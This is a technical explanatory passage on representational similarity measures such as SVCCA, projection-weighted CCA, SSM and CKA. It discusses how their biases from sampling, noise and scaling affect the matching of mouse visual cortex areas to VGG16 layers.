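SVCCA takes an unweighted average of its canonical correlations, so the fortieth direction counts as much as the first. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, questioned this after following networks through training. They compared each layer with its own final state and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled early remained stable, while the 100 that had settled least kept changing. They concluded that the changing directions were mostly noise, which an unweighted average counts as much as the stable directions.

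Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original responses. Let $\mathbf h_i$ be the $i$-th canonical pattern in $X$, scaled to length 1, and $\mathbf x_j$ the responses of neuron $j$ across the images. The score is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\mathbf h_i\cdot\mathbf x_j|$$

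Morcos and colleagues compared the plain average of the canonical correlations, SVCCA and the projection-weighted average on artificial data where they knew which part was signal. The first system had 200 neurons with responses to 2,000 data points. Between 20 and 199 of the neurons carried signal, and the rest carried weaker noise. The second system contained a rotated copy of the same signal and fresh noise, so the two systems shared only the signal. As the share of signal neurons fell, the plain average increasingly underestimated the similarity. SVCCA did better, and the projection-weighted average was the least affected.

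The test deliberately used weak noise, which suits a method that gives weak directions little weight. Morcos and colleagues justify this choice by noting that engineers can often remove a network's smallest weights without harming it. Noise in cortical recordings may not be weak, since an unreliable neuron can still have large responses. The tutorial describes both SVCCA and projection weighting as heuristics based on the idea that directions with little variance may not carry meaningful signal.

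SVCCA and projection weighting give similar results in the tutorial's example, which compares a 500-unit layer in two networks trained on handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. The plain average is 0.41, SVCCA with 20 directions gives 0.73, and projection weighting gives 0.72 without requiring a choice of how many directions to keep.

Projection weighting is asymmetric because the weights come from only one of the two systems. Suppose systems $X$ and $Y$ each have two patterns, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and each pattern is carried by its own neuron. The systems share only one pattern, the larger one in $X$ and the smaller one in $Y$, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. The score is 3/4 with weights from $X$ and 1/4 with weights from $Y$. A comparison of cortex with a network would have to state which side supplied the weights, or average the two results, as Kornblith and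 colleagues did in their tests.

Weighting also doesn't solve the problem of having too few images. When every canonical correlation is 1, any weighted average of them is 1 as well. With 118 images, an analyst would still have to reduce the number of directions first.

### Mean squared correlation

Another variant squares each canonical correlation before averaging:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i^2=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i,k}(\mathbf p_i\cdot\mathbf q_k)^2$$

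When both systems have $r$ directions, this is linear CKA with every variance set to 1. It is also the fraction of variance in one system's patterns that a linear regression on the other's explains, averaged over patterns. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the correlations and the dot products in the projection weighting formula gives the share of variance in $X$ that a linear regression on $Y$ explains.

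Squaring lowers weak correlations proportionally more than strong ones, so it can change which layer scores highest. Suppose one layer has correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with a cortical area and another has two correlations of 0.55. The second layer scores higher on the plain average, at 0.55 against 0.50, but the first scores higher on the mean square, at 0.41 against 0.30. Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity measures could match corresponding layers of two networks. Squaring improved SVCCA slightly, but linear CKA did far better than either version.

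### The Fourier shortcut

CCA takes a lot of computation when a layer has many units. Layer 1 of VGG16 has 262,144 units in the mouse comparison, so its covariance matrix would have about 69 billion entries. Raghu and colleagues reduce the computation by applying a discrete Fourier transform to each channel, which expresses the channel's map as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. The transform is a kind of rotation, so it doesn't change the canonical correlations.

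Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated across the images if the layers below use only convolution and pooling and treat the image as if its opposite edges were joined, and if the image set contains every shifted copy of every image. An analyst then needs only the covariances between channels at the same frequency. For layer 1, these form 4,096 separate blocks of 64×64 entries, or about 17 million entries in total. Natural images come close to the required symmetry under shifts even without the copies, according to Raghu and colleagues' measurements on one channel of a network.

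The shortcut is of little use for cortical data. The transform requires channels with one copy of the same filter at every position, and recorded neurons do not form such channels. The shortcut is also unnecessary with only 118 images, because an analyst can obtain the same patterns from the 118×118 matrix of dot products between images.

Raghu and colleagues describe another way to handle convolutional layers, which treats each position in the map as a separate data point and each channel as a single neuron. For layer 1, this would turn 118 rows into 483,328 and remove the shortage of data points. But the positions in the two systems must match, so the method works only for comparing two versions of the same layer.

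### Does each neuron's scale matter?

A reviewer of the 2019 paper by Shi and colleagues pointed out that deconvolution cannot recover the absolute scale of a neuron's activity, so each column is multiplied by an unknown factor. The reviewer thought this would not affect SSM but was unsure about SVCCA. Shi and colleagues replied that SVCCA is invariant to linear transformations, so scaling doesn't affect it either.

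Rescaling individual neurons doesn't affect CCA, but it can change an SVCCA score because the SVD step selects directions by their variance. Suppose an analyst keeps one direction from a network layer and one from two neurons whose responses are uncorrelated. The first neuron has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1, so SVD keeps the first neuron's direction. If the direction kept from the layer is perfectly correlated with it, the score is 1. Multiplying the second neuron's responses by 3 raises its standard deviation to 3, so SVD keeps that neuron's direction instead. The score drops to 0, although both neurons carry the same information as before.

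Kornblith and colleagues list SVCCA as ignoring invertible linear transformations only if the reduction keeps the same directions. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild case of this dependence in their networks. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's units, changed which directions made up 99% of the variance, so the normalised layer was nearly but not perfectly similar to the one before it. Keeping 40 of 117 directions discards more, so unknown scales could have a larger effect in the mouse data.

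The reviewer's assumption about SSM is also wrong. Suppose four neurons respond (1, 1, 0, 0) to image A, (0, 1, 0, 0) to image B and (1, 0, 1, 0) to image C. The table shows the Pearson correlations between the responses to each pair of images, before and after multiplying the first neuron's responses by 10.

| Image pair | Original correlation | After rescaling one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.58 | −0.24 |
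| A and C | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| B and C | −0.58 | −0.38 |

Before the change, A resembles B more than it resembles C. Afterwards, A and C are almost identical, because the first neuron responds to both and now dominates the calculation. If a network layer ranked the three pairs in the original order, its SSM with these neurons would fall from 1 to 0.5. Multiplying every neuron's responses by the same factor would change neither SSM nor SVCCA, so the problem arises only when the factors differ between neurons.

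The dimension theorem limits how much a better measure could fix this. Every invertible linear transformation consists of a rotation, a rescaling of individual columns (neurons) and another rotation, so a measure that ignored both rotation and the scale of single neurons would ignore every invertible linear transformation. The theorem implies that such a measure would give every layer the same score here, because there are only 118 images and thousands of neurons.

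*Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* describes standardising each neuron's responses before the analysis as common practice for CCA. This cancels the unknown factors exactly for both SSM and SVCCA. Rotation can then change the scores, however, because the standardised values depend on which neurons the analyst started with. A simple check on the mouse results would be to multiply each neuron's column by a random factor, recompute both scores, and repeat this many times to see whether the best-matching layers change.

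## Matching a cortical area to a network layer

SSM and SVCCA each give one number for one cortical area and one network layer. VGG16 has 19 numbered layers, counting the input, so each area gets 19 scores from each measure. Shi and colleagues condense these into two numbers. The pseudo-depth is the index of the layer with the highest score, and the similarity score is the value at that layer. If $R$ is the area's representation matrix, $V_\ell$ the matrix of layer $\ell$, and $M$ the chosen measure, then

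$$d^*=\underset{\ell}{\arg\max}\;M(R,V_\ell),\qquad s^*=M(R,V_{d^*})$$

An area's pseudo-depth and its similarity score can vary independently. An area may have a pseudo-depth in the middle of the network and still have a low similarity score, meaning that even its best-matching layer is a poor match. The full name in the 2019 paper is "VGG16-pseudo-depth" because a different network could give a different value. The value also depends on the similarity measure.

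### Reading a similarity curve

Plotting the 19 scores in layer order gives a similarity curve. Suppose an area scores 0.10 at layer 0, the pixels themselves. The score rises to 0.24 at layer 4 and 0.38 at layer 8, peaks at 0.40 at layer 9, then falls to 0.39 at layer 10 and 0.22 at layer 18. The area's pseudo-depth is 9 and its similarity score is 0.40. If the scores vary by about 0.02 when the analyst draws a different sample of neurons, layer 8 or 10 could easily have scored highest, so "8 to 10" describes the result better than "9".

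Shi and colleagues draw many random samples of neurons, plot the standard deviation as a band around the curve, and circle the layers they consider indistinguishable from the peak, but they do not state their rule for circling. The width of the band is a poor guide to whether a layer differs from the peak, because part of the error is common to all layers and a noisy sample may lower the whole curve without moving its peak. A more direct check is to find the best layer in each sample and count how often each layer scores highest.

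When the curve is flat, the choice of highest-scoring layer is close to arbitrary. If seven layers have the same true score and independent errors of equal size, each has a one-in-seven chance of scoring highest. If one layer's true score is 0.01 above that of the other six, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, that layer scores highest in only about 41% of samples. A flat top can span half the network, so two areas with nearly identical curves may receive very different pseudo-depths.

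VGG16 tends to produce flat SSM curves because its layers resemble one another. If the similarity matrices of two layers have a rank correlation of $r$, their SSM scores with any cortical area can differ by at most $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. For $r=0.98$ the limit is 0.2, and actual differences are usually much smaller. In the MouseNet paper, Shi and colleagues calculated SSM between every pair of layers in a network and mapped the layers so that similar ones lie close together. VGG16's layers formed a cluster both before and after training. The paper's index of layer spread was 0.36 for the trained VGG16 and 1.57 for the trained MouseNet.

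### The VGG19 check

Nobody knows the correct pseudo-depth of a mouse area, so Shi and colleagues tested the method on populations whose order they knew. They took four layers of VGG19, which has one more convolutional layer than VGG16 in each of its last three blocks, and treated them like unknown brain areas. They sampled 100, 2,000 or 8,000 units from each layer and compared the sample with every layer of VGG16.

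With 2,000 units, both SSM and SVCCA placed the four layers in the right order on the VGG16 scale. A random ordering would have a 1 in 24 chance of being right. The curves changed little between 2,000 and 8,000 units.

This test is easier than the comparison with mouse cortex. VGG19 has the same filter size, pooling scheme and training photographs as VGG16, and the first seven layers of the two networks have an identical design. VGG19's units also give the same response each time an image is repeated, and its four tested layers are spread through the network, which makes them easier to order than populations that lie close together. Success therefore shows that the method can order the layers of a similar network, which is necessary but far from sufficient for ordering cortical areas.

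### Other yardstick networks

The first version of the paper used only the VGG family. NeurIPS 2019 accepted the paper and published three reviewers' reports. Two of these reviewers objected to the choice of networks. One doubted that VGG16 was a good model of mouse cortex at all, and argued that a shallower network such as AlexNet would have been more relevant because the mouse areas matched VGG16's middle layers. The other asked for copies of the same network trained from different random weights, and thought that leaving them out made the work less significant.

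Shi and colleagues responded by repeating their experiments with four more networks. Two were AlexNet, which has only five convolutional layers, and ResNet18, which has shortcut connections that carry a signal past pairs of convolutions. The other two were VGG16 networks trained from different starting weights, with images prepared differently than for the original. All four gave useful similarity curves and distinguished the VGG19 layers, and the main conclusions about the mouse held qualitatively.

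These repeats answer the objection only for SSM. Shi and colleagues did not run them with SVCCA, the measure whose pseudo-depths changed when they resized the images.

### Image size and receptive fields

A cortical area might match a middle layer because its neurons respond to similar features, or simply because their receptive fields are about as large as the units'. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of a unit's receptive field after $L$ layers as

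$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. For layer 7 of VGG16 the sum is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 8 = 24 pixels.

If only receptive field size mattered, resizing the images would shift the best-matching layer by a predictable amount. Suppose an area's receptive fields cover a quarter of the image's width. In a 64-pixel image that is 16 pixels, the size of layer 6's receptive fields. In a 128-pixel image it is 32 pixels, which matches layer 8, and in a 32-pixel image it is 8 pixels, which falls between layers 3 and 4.

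Shi and colleagues ran this control with images 32, 64 and 128 pixels across. The SSM pseudo-depths hardly changed. As the images grew, the SVCCA pseudo-depths moved to later layers, in the direction that receptive field matching predicts, but stayed in the middle of the network. They concluded that the match with the middle layers was robust, but that differences between areas might not be. VISp has smaller receptive fields than the other mouse areas, which could by itself give it an earlier SVCCA match.

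A rough calculation suggests that receptive field size doesn't fully explain which layers VISp matches. In the MouseNet paper, Shi and colleagues put VISp's receptive fields at about 11 degrees and treat one degree as one pixel. VGG16's receptive fields are 10 pixels wide at layer 4 and 14 at layer 5, so matching by size would place VISp at one of those layers, earlier than the middle layers it matched.

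The formula gives the largest patch that can influence a unit, but the pixels in that patch do not influence it equally. With two stacked 3×3 convolutions, the central pixel can reach the unit by nine routes and a corner pixel by only one. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), the effective receptive field, the part with a substantial influence, grows much more slowly with depth than researchers had thought. This weakens the calculation, because the layer that matches 11 degrees may come after layer 5.

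Work on macaques has separated the two explanations more carefully. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, predicted the responses of 166 V1 neurons from weighted sums of VGG19's units. The fifth convolutional layer did best, explaining 51.6% of the explainable variance, compared with 31% for the first. Its receptive fields were about as large as the neurons'. When Cadena and colleagues rescaled the images by 0.67 and 1.5, the best layer shifted towards the one whose receptive fields then matched the neurons' in size. The fifth layer at the original scale still gave the best result, though an earlier layer with smaller images came close, so both receptive field size and features seem to affect the match.

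*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* treats image size as a setting to optimise, on the grounds that even a network unit that computes exactly the same function as a neuron will look like a bad match at the wrong scale. The researchers choose the size at which the model best predicts responses to images set aside for this choice. Shi and colleagues instead fixed the size in advance, based on the mouse's visual acuity.

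The image size used in training also complicates the match. An animal that fills half of a photograph spans 112 pixels in the 224-pixel images that VGG16 learned from, but only 32 in the 64-pixel images of the mouse comparison, so a filter that learned to detect part of a face may now cover the whole head. Training at the smaller size affects how well the network matches mouse cortex. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) predicted mouse responses from the best layer of each network they tested. A VGG16 trained at 64 pixels scored 33.2% on their noise-corrected scale for Neuropixels recordings, against 26.0% for one trained at 224. For calcium imaging, the scores were 27.1% and 20.4%. These scores measure how good the best match is, but don't show whether training at the smaller size also changes which layer matches best.

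### Comparing depths between networks

The same layer number can mean different things in different networks. The table compares the four designs, using Shi and colleagues' layer numbering and values calculated from the published architectures. The last column gives the layer at which the feature map for a 224-pixel image shrinks to about 14×14, and that layer's position as a fraction of the network's depth.

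| Network | Last layer | Convolutions up to layer 7 | Receptive field at layer 7 (pixels) | Map shrinks to about 14×14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 5 | 163 | Layer 4 (0.50) |
| ResNet18 | 19 | 6 | 51 | Layer 11 (0.58) |
| VGG16 | 18 | 5 | 24 | Layer 14 (0.78) |
| VGG19 | 21 | 5 | 24 | Layer 16 (0.76) |

Layer 7 is near the end of AlexNet but well before the middle of VGG16. In AlexNet, a unit in this layer has a receptive field wider than a 64-pixel image.

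Dividing the layer number by the total does not make layers comparable across networks, because networks shrink their maps at different points. Huang and colleagues found that the best-matching layer for mouse cortex always came after the step from 28×28 to 14×14 maps. This step follows four of the eight blocks of layers in ResNet18, but only 11 of 50 in ResNet152. As a result, the best-matching layers were at a significantly greater relative depth in shallow networks than in deep ones, although the cortical data were the same. Whether mouse cortex matches "the middle" of a network therefore depends partly on where the designers put the pooling.

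Picking a single layer also assumes that each layer has only one counterpart. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, argue that this assumption fails when networks differ in depth. Their method matches all layers at once and can divide a layer's match among several counterparts. When they compared language models of different sizes, one layer of the shallower model often corresponded to several consecutive layers of the deeper one. Choosing the best match for each layer independently gave noisier matches and left many layers unmatched.

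Their method requires every layer to receive an equal share of the matching, so it is unsuitable for testing whether mouse areas form a sequence. With six areas and 19 layers, each area would have to be matched to the equivalent of just over three layers. The method would spread the areas from the input to the last layer even if all six resembled the same middle layer.

The best-matching layer can also depend on the kind of test. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, replaced a layer's activity with brain activity and checked whether the network could still recognise the object. In three datasets, every region along the ventral pathway matched later layers best, including the early regions that similarity measures usually match with early layers.

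Comparing networks by their highest similarity score favours deeper ones, because more layers give a network more chances to score well by luck. If the scores of unrelated layers vary independently around the same average, the highest of AlexNet's nine will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, and the highest of VGG16's 19 about 1.8. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) demonstrated the effect with linear CKA on random numbers. The highest score over all pairs of layers was systematically larger for two 128-layer models than for two 2-layer models, although the layers were unrelated.

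To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images in one system, using the same new order for all its layers, and record the highest score. Repeating this many times shows how high the maximum gets by chance. Correcting each layer separately before taking the maximum does not remove the inflation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same correction to all its measures. The inflation mainly affects comparisons between networks, since mouse areas compared with the same VGG16 are all matched against the same 19 layers.

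## Effects of recording only some neurons and showing few images

An analyst can read out every unit of VGG16 for any number of images, but the mouse data cover only 118 images and a small fraction of each area's neurons. If samples of this size changed which layer scored highest, an area's pseudo-depth would partly reflect the limited sampling. Before analyzing the mouse data, Shi and colleagues tested this by treating layers of VGG16 as if they were partly recorded brain areas.

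### Testing VGG16 against itself

The researchers compared layers 1, 7, 10 and 15 of a network with every layer of that network, using different numbers of images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. With about 120 images, the similarity curves varied little between random sets of images, and each layer's curve peaked at that layer.

The position of the peak proves little here, because the test compares a layer's matrix with itself, and both measures give identical matrices the maximum score of 1. The useful information is how far below 1 the other layers score. Adding images beyond 120 sharpened the SVCCA peaks but did not make the layers easier to distinguish with SSM.

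A likely reason is chance alignment, which raises SVCCA scores when there are few images. With 40 directions, the average squared correlation between unrelated populations falls from 0.34 for 118 images to 0.04 for 1,000. Reducing this chance correlation widens the gap between the matching layer's score and those of the other layers. SSM has no comparable chance baseline, so extra images make its scores more precise without changing their average much.

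Shi and colleagues next varied the number of units, comparing random samples of units from the same four layers with the complete layers. Small samples greatly lowered the scores. About 1,000 units were enough to identify the best-matching layer consistently, and about 2,000 gave scores close to those for a whole layer. Thousands of units also gave a good approximation when they repeated the test with their four other reference networks, using SSM.

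A sample of 2,000 units was enough for both layer 1, where it is less than 1% of the units, and layer 15, where it is about a quarter. This suggests that the number of units sampled matters more than the fraction of the layer. That is encouraging for work on cortex, where even a large survey records a small fraction of the neurons.

### Noise in the recordings

One of the paper's reviewers objected that all these tests used network units, which respond identically every time. Mouse neurons are much less reliable, so a sample size that works for VGG16 might be too small for the mouse.

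In their published paper, Shi and colleagues bootstrapped over trials. They repeatedly resampled each image's trials with replacement, drew a new sample of neurons, and recalculated the SSM curves for the mouse areas, and their main conclusions held.

An average of 50 trials already contains some noise, and bootstrapping those trials adds about the same amount again, so each resampled average is about as noisy as an average of 25 fresh trials. A result that holds despite the added noise does not depend on having all 50 trials. But the bootstrap cannot show how high the scores would be without noise, or how many noisy neurons it would take to match 2,000 noiseless units. The paper reports bootstrap results only for SSM.

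### How a small sample of neurons lowers a score

Later work on linear CKA explains why small samples lower the score and by how much. With few images, ordinary linear CKA tends to be too high, partly because its similarity matrices include each image's similarity to itself. Researchers commonly use a corrected version that leaves out these entries. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, call it stimulus-corrected and show that it is too low when the sample of neurons is small. Its expected value is approximately

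$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}_S]\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_a-1}{Q_a}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_b-1}{Q_b}\right)}}$$

Here CKA is the true value for all neurons and all possible images, $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two systems, and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the systems' effective dimensionalities. Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of directions that carry a representation's variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, it is

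$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Ten directions with equal variance give 10. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2, because the first carries 90% of the variance.

The problem arises in the denominator of CKA, which compares each population with itself. In a sample of $Q$ neurons, the similarity between two images is the average of $Q$ products, one per neuron, each of which multiplies the neuron's response to one image by its response to the other. The denominator uses the square of this average, which expands into $Q^2$ terms, one for every ordered pair of neurons. In $Q(Q-1)$ of these terms the two neurons are different, and the terms give the correct squared similarity on average. In the other $Q$ terms a neuron is paired with itself. Averaged over pairs of images, those terms are $\gamma$ times too large. The squared similarity is therefore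 too large by a factor of

$$\frac{Q(Q-1)+\gamma Q}{Q^2}=1+\frac{\gamma-1}{Q}$$

The numerator pairs neurons from one system with neurons from the other, so it has no such terms and is correct on average. The inflated denominator therefore makes the score too low. The formula assumes that every neuron's responses have the same variance, and it ignores random variation in the estimates of the numerator and denominator.

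When an analyst compares cortex with a complete network layer, only the incomplete sampling of cortex lowers the score. The table gives the average fraction of the true score that remains.

| Neurons sampled | Dimensionality 50 | Dimensionality 300 | Dimensionality 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

So the number of neurons needed depends on the population's dimensionality. The rule of 2,000 units comes from VGG16 layers and may not hold for a cortical area with higher dimensionality.

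These figures are for stimulus-corrected linear CKA and are only suggestive for SSM, though the mechanism is similar. Image similarities calculated from few neurons contain random errors, which weaken their correlation with another set of similarities.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the effect of noise. Suppose each neuron's averaged responses contain independent noise, with a variance $r$ times that of the signal. The terms that pair a neuron with itself are multiplied by $(1+r)^2$, which has the same effect as multiplying the dimensionality by that factor. If noise and signal have equal variance, the factor is 4. With a dimensionality of 300, a sample of 2,000 such neurons would retain 0.79 of the true score, the same as 500 noiseless neurons. This supports the reviewer's concern that a test on noiseless units underestimates how many neurons a recording needs.

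### Why pseudo-depth is more robust than the score

In the formula, the factor for the cortical sample is the same for every network layer. Recording fewer neurons therefore multiplies every layer's similarity score by the same number on average, so the peak stays at the same layer. This fits the results of Shi and colleagues, who needed fewer units to identify the best layer than to approximate its score.

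The peak still becomes harder to find, because a sample that halves the scores also halves the gaps between layers. Random errors are then more likely to give the wrong layer the highest score.

SVCCA is also lower when the sample is small, but the reduction can differ between layers. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* traces this to the directions that SVD finds. High-variance directions change little when fewer neurons are sampled, but lower-variance directions mix together, so the sixth direction in a sample may combine many directions from the full population.

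The paper uses a simulated brain area and two models to show that recording few neurons can change which model scores higher. The comparison uses 200 images and an SVCCA that keeps ten directions. One model shares mainly the brain area's three strongest directions, and the other shares mainly the next three. The second model scores higher when every neuron is included, but the first scores higher with only 30 neurons, because the directions it shares are better preserved when only some neurons are sampled.

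The same could happen with two layers of VGG16. If an early layer shared a mouse area's strong directions and a later layer shared its weaker ones, a small sample would make the early layer seem more similar to the area and lower the area's pseudo-depth. The effect should be much milder with 2,000 neurons and 118 images than in the simulation, which had far fewer neurons than images. But the weakest of the 40 directions that Shi and colleagues kept are most vulnerable to it.

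The paper also proposes a way to estimate what SVCCA and linear CKA would be for the full population. The method assumes that the variances of successive directions fall as a power law, estimates how quickly they fall, and works out how much sampling has mixed the directions. The researchers tested it on 20 of 103 neurons recorded in macaque V2. The estimated scores were consistently higher than the raw ones, and some models with low raw scores overtook models with higher ones. The method recovers only the strongest directions, and it assumes that averaging over trials has already removed most of the noise.

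### Comparing areas with different dimensionalities

Scores from different areas are not comparable if the areas' dimensionalities differ, even when the same number of neurons is used from each. Suppose one area has dimensionality 50 and a true CKA of 0.40 with its best layer, and another has dimensionality 1,000 and a true CKA of 0.45. With 2,000 neurons from each, the expected scores are about 0.40 and 0.37, which reverses their order.

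When Chun and colleagues compared recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT with two convolutional networks, correcting for the number of electrodes barely changed the V1 scores but generally raised the V4 and IT scores substantially. The uncorrected V4 and IT scores were still rising when the researchers used every available electrode.

An analyst could check for this problem in the mouse by estimating each area's dimensionality, but a small data set distorts that estimate too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the usual estimate from $P$ images and $Q$ neurons approximately follows

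$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{usual}}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The estimate can't exceed the number of images, however high the true dimensionality is. With 118 images and 2,000 neurons, a population with a true dimensionality of 300 would have an estimate of about 81, and one with a true dimensionality of 1,000 would have an estimate of about 100. The two populations would look nearly alike, although their losses in the table above are quite different.

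Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by averaging only over terms in which all the images and all the neurons are different. They tested the corrected estimate by discarding images or neurons from recordings of mouse V1, macaque V4 and IT, and human IT. It stayed almost constant, while the usual estimate fell. They also describe a version that removes the effect of noise by combining two trials per image, which the mouse survey could easily supply.

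### Sampling with replacement

The survey recorded far more neurons in some areas than in others. To compare areas fairly, Shi and colleagues drew the same number of neurons from each, usually 2,000. They drew with replacement, so a sample could include the same neuron several times. Samples from areas with fewer recorded neurons therefore tend to contain more duplicates.

If an area has $N$ recorded neurons, $D$ draws with replacement are expected to include

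$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{D}\right]$$

different neurons. The table applies this to the counts that Shi and colleagues list in the MouseNet paper. The 2019 paper does not give counts by area, so its exact numbers may differ. The last three columns are calculations from those counts and do not appear in either paper.

| Area | Neurons recorded | Different neurons in 2,000 draws | Equivalent sample size | Fraction of true CKA left at dimensionality 300 |
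|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISp | 14,173 | 1,865 | 1,753 | 0.92 |
| VISl | 8,748 | 1,788 | 1,628 | 0.92 |
| VISrl | 5,189 | 1,660 | 1,444 | 0.91 |
| VISpm | 4,771 | 1,634 | 1,409 | 0.91 |
| VISal | 4,396 | 1,607 | 1,375 | 0.91 |
| VISam | 2,040 | 1,275 | 1,010 | 0.88 |

The equivalent sample size is the number of distinct neurons that would lower CKA by the same amount. It is smaller than the number of distinct neurons in the sample because some neurons appear three or four times and count for more than the rest. Two copies of a neuron inflate the denominator just as a neuron paired with itself does, so the equivalent size is close to $1/(1/D+1/N)$.

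For VISam, 2,000 draws are equivalent to about 1,010 neurons. That is about as many as Shi and colleagues found necessary for a stable pseudo-depth, but only half the number they recommend for approximating the score. If every area had a dimensionality of 300 and the same true CKA, VISam would score about 5% below VISp because of sampling alone. At a dimensionality of 1,000, the gap would be about 11%.

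VISam and VISrl had the lowest similarity scores of the six areas. Shi and colleagues argued that 2,000 neurons were enough to make those low scores meaningful. Repeated neurons could explain a small part of VISam's low score, but they don't explain VISrl's, because VISal has fewer recorded neurons than VISrl and still scored higher.

Noise is a more serious problem for these comparisons. The MouseNet paper reports that neurons in VISpm, VISam and VISrl respond less reliably than those in the other three areas. Suppose VISp and VISam both have a dimensionality of 300, and the noise variance is half the signal variance in VISp and equal to it in VISam. Together with the repeated neurons, this noise would reduce the measured CKA to 0.85 of its true value in VISp and 0.68 in VISam. VISam would then score a fifth lower than VISp even if the two areas matched VGG16 equally well.

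Drawing without replacement would avoid duplicate neurons, but each sample would include nearly all of VISam's 2,040 neurons. The samples would hardly differ, making the bands around the similarity curve misleadingly narrow. Drawing with replacement gives bands that roughly reflect the uncertainty from recording about 2,000 neurons. These bands probably still understate the uncertainty, because resampling individual neurons ignores differences between mice, which resampling whole mice would include.

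Duplicate neurons matter more when Shi and colleagues divide areas by cortical layer or cell type, again drawing 2,000 neurons from each group. They note that most groups contain fewer than 2,000 neurons, and they show only cell types with more than 900. By the MouseNet counts, layer 5 of VISam has just 251 neurons, so 2,000 draws would include each one about eight times and be equivalent to only about 223 neurons. Layer 4 of VISp has 6,735, so 2,000 draws would be equivalent to about 1,540. At a dimensionality of 300, the layer 5 sample would retain 0.65 of the true CKA and the layer 4 sample would retain 0.92.

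### Correcting CKA for both neurons and images

Chun and colleagues' alternative to stimulus-corrected CKA leaves out the terms that pair a neuron with itself. Let $r_{i\alpha}$ be the response of neuron $\alpha$ to image $i$, after subtracting the neuron's mean. Apart from some further terms that make the centring exact, the new estimator replaces the squared similarity of images $i$ and $k$ as follows:

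$$\left(\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{\alpha}r_{i\alpha}r_{k\alpha}\right)^2\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}r_{i\alpha}r_{k\alpha}\,r_{i\beta}r_{k\beta}$$

For example, suppose the product of the responses to the two images is 3 for one of two neurons and 1 for the other. The usual formula squares the average of these products and gives 4. The new formula multiplies the two neurons' products together and gives 3.

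This makes the numerator and the parts of the denominator correct on average, but their ratio can still be slightly off. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator of CKA can be correct on average in every case. Chun and colleagues found that the remaining error was much smaller than the error they had removed. In a simulation, they compared two samples from identical populations with a dimensionality of 300, so the true CKA was 1. With 200 neurons in each sample, their formula predicts a stimulus-corrected score of about 0.40. The new estimator gave values close to 1.

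They also tested it on recordings from two macaques that viewed thousands of object photographs. The recordings came from 1,046 electrodes in one animal and 960 in the other, spread over V1, V4 and IT, and each electrode measured the combined activity of nearby neurons. For each area, they drew two non-overlapping sets of electrodes from the same animal. Both sets sample the same population, so the true CKA should be 1 on average. The older estimates were well below 1 and depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

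The new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT when comparing the same area in the two monkeys. A model's CKA of 0.3 with IT would therefore equal the agreement between these monkeys, although it would be poor if the highest possible value were 1. With only two monkeys, the values provide little information about how much agreement varies from one pair to another.

Trial-to-trial noise shared among neurons may also have lowered the similarity scores between the two monkeys. Shared noise increases the denominator of the score but not the numerator, because the noise in one monkey is independent of the noise in the other. Xiong and colleagues show that removing its effect completely requires at least two presentations of each image and a suitable estimator. They cite the macaque data as an example of a survey that shows many images only once. Comparing two sets of electrodes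 from one animal could fail to reveal this problem, because the same noise can affect both sets and make them look alike.

### A dispute over the standard correction

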